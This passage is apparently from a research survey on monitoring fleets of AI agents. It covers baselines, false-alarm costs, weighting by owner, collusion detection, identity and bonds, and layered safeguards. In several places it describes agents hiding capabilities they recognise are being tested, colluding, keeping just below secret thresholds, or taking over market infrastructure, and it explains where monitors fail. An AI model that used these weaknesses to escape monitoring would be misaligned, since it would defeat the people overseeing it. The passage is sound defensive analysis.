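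The method also requires a lot of computation. Bridgeford and Helm needed about three hours on one high-end processor per topic and date, because each agent answered every question 25 times. At that rate, 10,000 agents would take about 300 hours on the same small language model. In simulations, the test wrongly reported a change for 5% to 10% of unchanged agents, which would mean 500 to 1,000 false alarms per check of 10,000 unchanged agents. Bridgeford and Helm accepted the higher rate because reducing it would have quadrupled the computation.

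A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but then it reacts late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitored a question-answering model using a few human-labelled answers and another model's judgements. False alarms stayed below the target, but the true risk passed the allowed limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500. The comparison method raised its alarm at about step 530.

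A deeper limit is that agents may recognise a test. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can prove that an agent has a capability, but can't prove that it lacks one it has reason to hide. They suggest telling agents in some tests that nobody is monitoring them, to see whether they behave differently.

### Detecting and explaining a change

Using a fixed baseline alongside an adaptive one has moderate support, since Helm and colleagues tested each in simulation but not both together. The main drawback is the time spent on false alarms. Investigating the 4,000 honest agents flagged after the model update would take 333 hours at five minutes each. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing down or pausing low-priority agents when alarms exceed it. Otherwise, tired reviewers may start dismissing alarms without reading them.

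An alarm on the average of the whole fleet produces far fewer alerts. With one check a day and a threshold of 3, chance alone would trigger it about once a year. In the example, the large owner's shift moves the fleet's mean by 0.8 standard deviations. If agents' readings fluctuated independently, the mean of 10,000 agents would normally vary by 0.01, so the shift would clearly trigger the alarm. But near-copies often get busy at the same time. With a correlation of 0.2 between agents, the mean normally varies by about 0.45, so a shift of 0.8 raises no alarm.

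Helm and colleagues note that separate charts for individual agents might show which ones caused a change, but running thousands of charts would multiply the false alarms.

Linking baseline updates to recorded causes helps explain a change once an alarm has detected it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends keeping approvals and change records for prompts and settings, and tracking outside suppliers' changes to their models. In one example, a faulty update fills a legal agent's database with outdated case law, and nobody notices because the operator doesn't record when the database was refreshed. Such records would provide dates for some changes that otherwise look like undated learning.

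The evidence for this safeguard still comes only from quality control. If each of the 200 owners changed a prompt or tool once a month, the marketplace would have about seven changes a day to review. The marketplace would also depend on owners to report their changes truthfully, whereas a single operator can log its own changes automatically.

### Owner weights and coordination tests

Equal weight per owner performs well in the calculation, but it has little experimental support. BlindGuard, XG-Guard and the charts of Helm and colleagues all count agents, not owners. Equal weighting also depends on accurate ownership records. If the large owner could pose as 50 owners with 40 agents each, its share of the baseline would return to 20% and its typical agent's score to 2.7.

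A large owner whose agents do unusual but legitimate work could trigger many false alarms. The monitor would flag 1,670 of its 2,000 agents, as many as if they were colluding. Comparing only agents with the same task would reduce this problem, but if only ten owners share a task, five of them could take over its baseline. An operator that owns the whole fleet could give equal weight to each configuration (a model and its instructions), so that 2,000 copies of one configuration count no more than a single unusual agent.

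Coordination tests have worked better in experiments than in realistic conditions. A fleet of 10,000 agents contains almost 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs would produce about 500,000 false alarms. Comparing the 200 owners instead leaves 19,900 pairs and about 199 false alarms, but it can't find collusion among agents that belong to one owner. If the task has a scoring rule, the operator can check who gains from the agents' choices, as Nakamura and colleagues did, rather than treat similar behavior as proof of collusion.

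Published accuracy figures can also mislead readers about how much work false alarms will create. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated that attacks or anomalies made up between 39% and 81% of the mixed test sets for three detectors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs are attacks, 95% of its alarms are correct. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Coordination tests are therefore better suited to choosing which agents to investigate than to shutting agents down automatically.

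### Two frameworks for identity, reputation and collusion

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that human-level general intelligence first emerges from many cooperating agents instead of a single system. It proposes that such agents trade in controlled markets, separated from the open internet. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would need a permanent cryptographic identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. These identities would provide the ownership records that equal weighting requires, but only inside the market.

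For agents in open environments, Reid and colleagues suggest linking every agent to a person who holds a credential that each person can obtain only once. They acknowledge that existing ways of enforcing this limit, such as checking official documents and phone numbers, are hard to scale. Technical standards for digital credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult when no central service is in contact with everyone who might check it. The usual remedy is to give credentials short expiry dates, but this works poorly for long-running agents.

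Both frameworks call for reputation systems that resist Sybil identities. Reid and colleagues propose discounting endorsements that trace back to the same owner. They add that language models tend to overweight praise when summarising reports, so a system must also reward negative feedback. They know of no deployed system that does both.

Tomašev and colleagues would also require an agent to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work. The agent would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The size of the bond depends heavily on the overseer's accuracy. If the overseer caught 45% of collusion and wrongly punished 1% of honest conduct, roughly the rates of the decision probe that Mohsin and Rahman tested, the bond would have to exceed $2,200 to deter an agent that could gain $1,000. An honest agent with the same bond would lose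 an average of $22 per task.

Tomašev and colleagues propose detecting collusion by searching transaction records for circular payments and price-fixing. Reid and colleagues would look for matching price changes and for bids that reinforce one another. They would also require marketplace members to share monitoring data, because an owner may profit from its agents' collusion and has little reason to report it. In an open environment, no platform mediates between the agents, so nobody can collect such data.

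Both frameworks recommend keeping secret the thresholds that trigger automatic restrictions, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy makes gradual manipulation harder, but it doesn't stop a majority from moving a population baseline. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of a central market's infrastructure. Whoever controlled the directory of owners could decide which votes count.

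Neither framework reports experiments of its own. Tomašev and colleagues state that many of their measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. Neither framework gives a false-alarm rate for population-level monitoring or explains how to estimate normal behaviour when much of the population may be colluding. Reid and colleagues come closest by advising that an agent's drift be measured against a baseline kept by its own organisation, but they don't specify how to keep that baseline clean or when to replace it.

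### Combining safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues expect several layers of defence to be robust if they mostly fail for different reasons. Three independent safeguards that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 0.8%. But if all three relied on the same ownership records, one set of false records could defeat them all.

False alarms also add up. If five independent safeguards each wrongly flag 1% of agents per check, about 490 honest agents in a fleet of 10,000 will set off at least one. Investigating only agents that set off two or more would reduce this to about ten, although the operator would miss misconduct that only one safeguard can detect.

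Alarms from two safeguards are weak evidence of misconduct if something else can trigger both. A model update, for example, can trigger both the alarm based on the fixed baseline and the one based on the fleet's average. A failed test task is stronger evidence, provided the operator has checked that the new model can do the task when it runs apart from the fleet.
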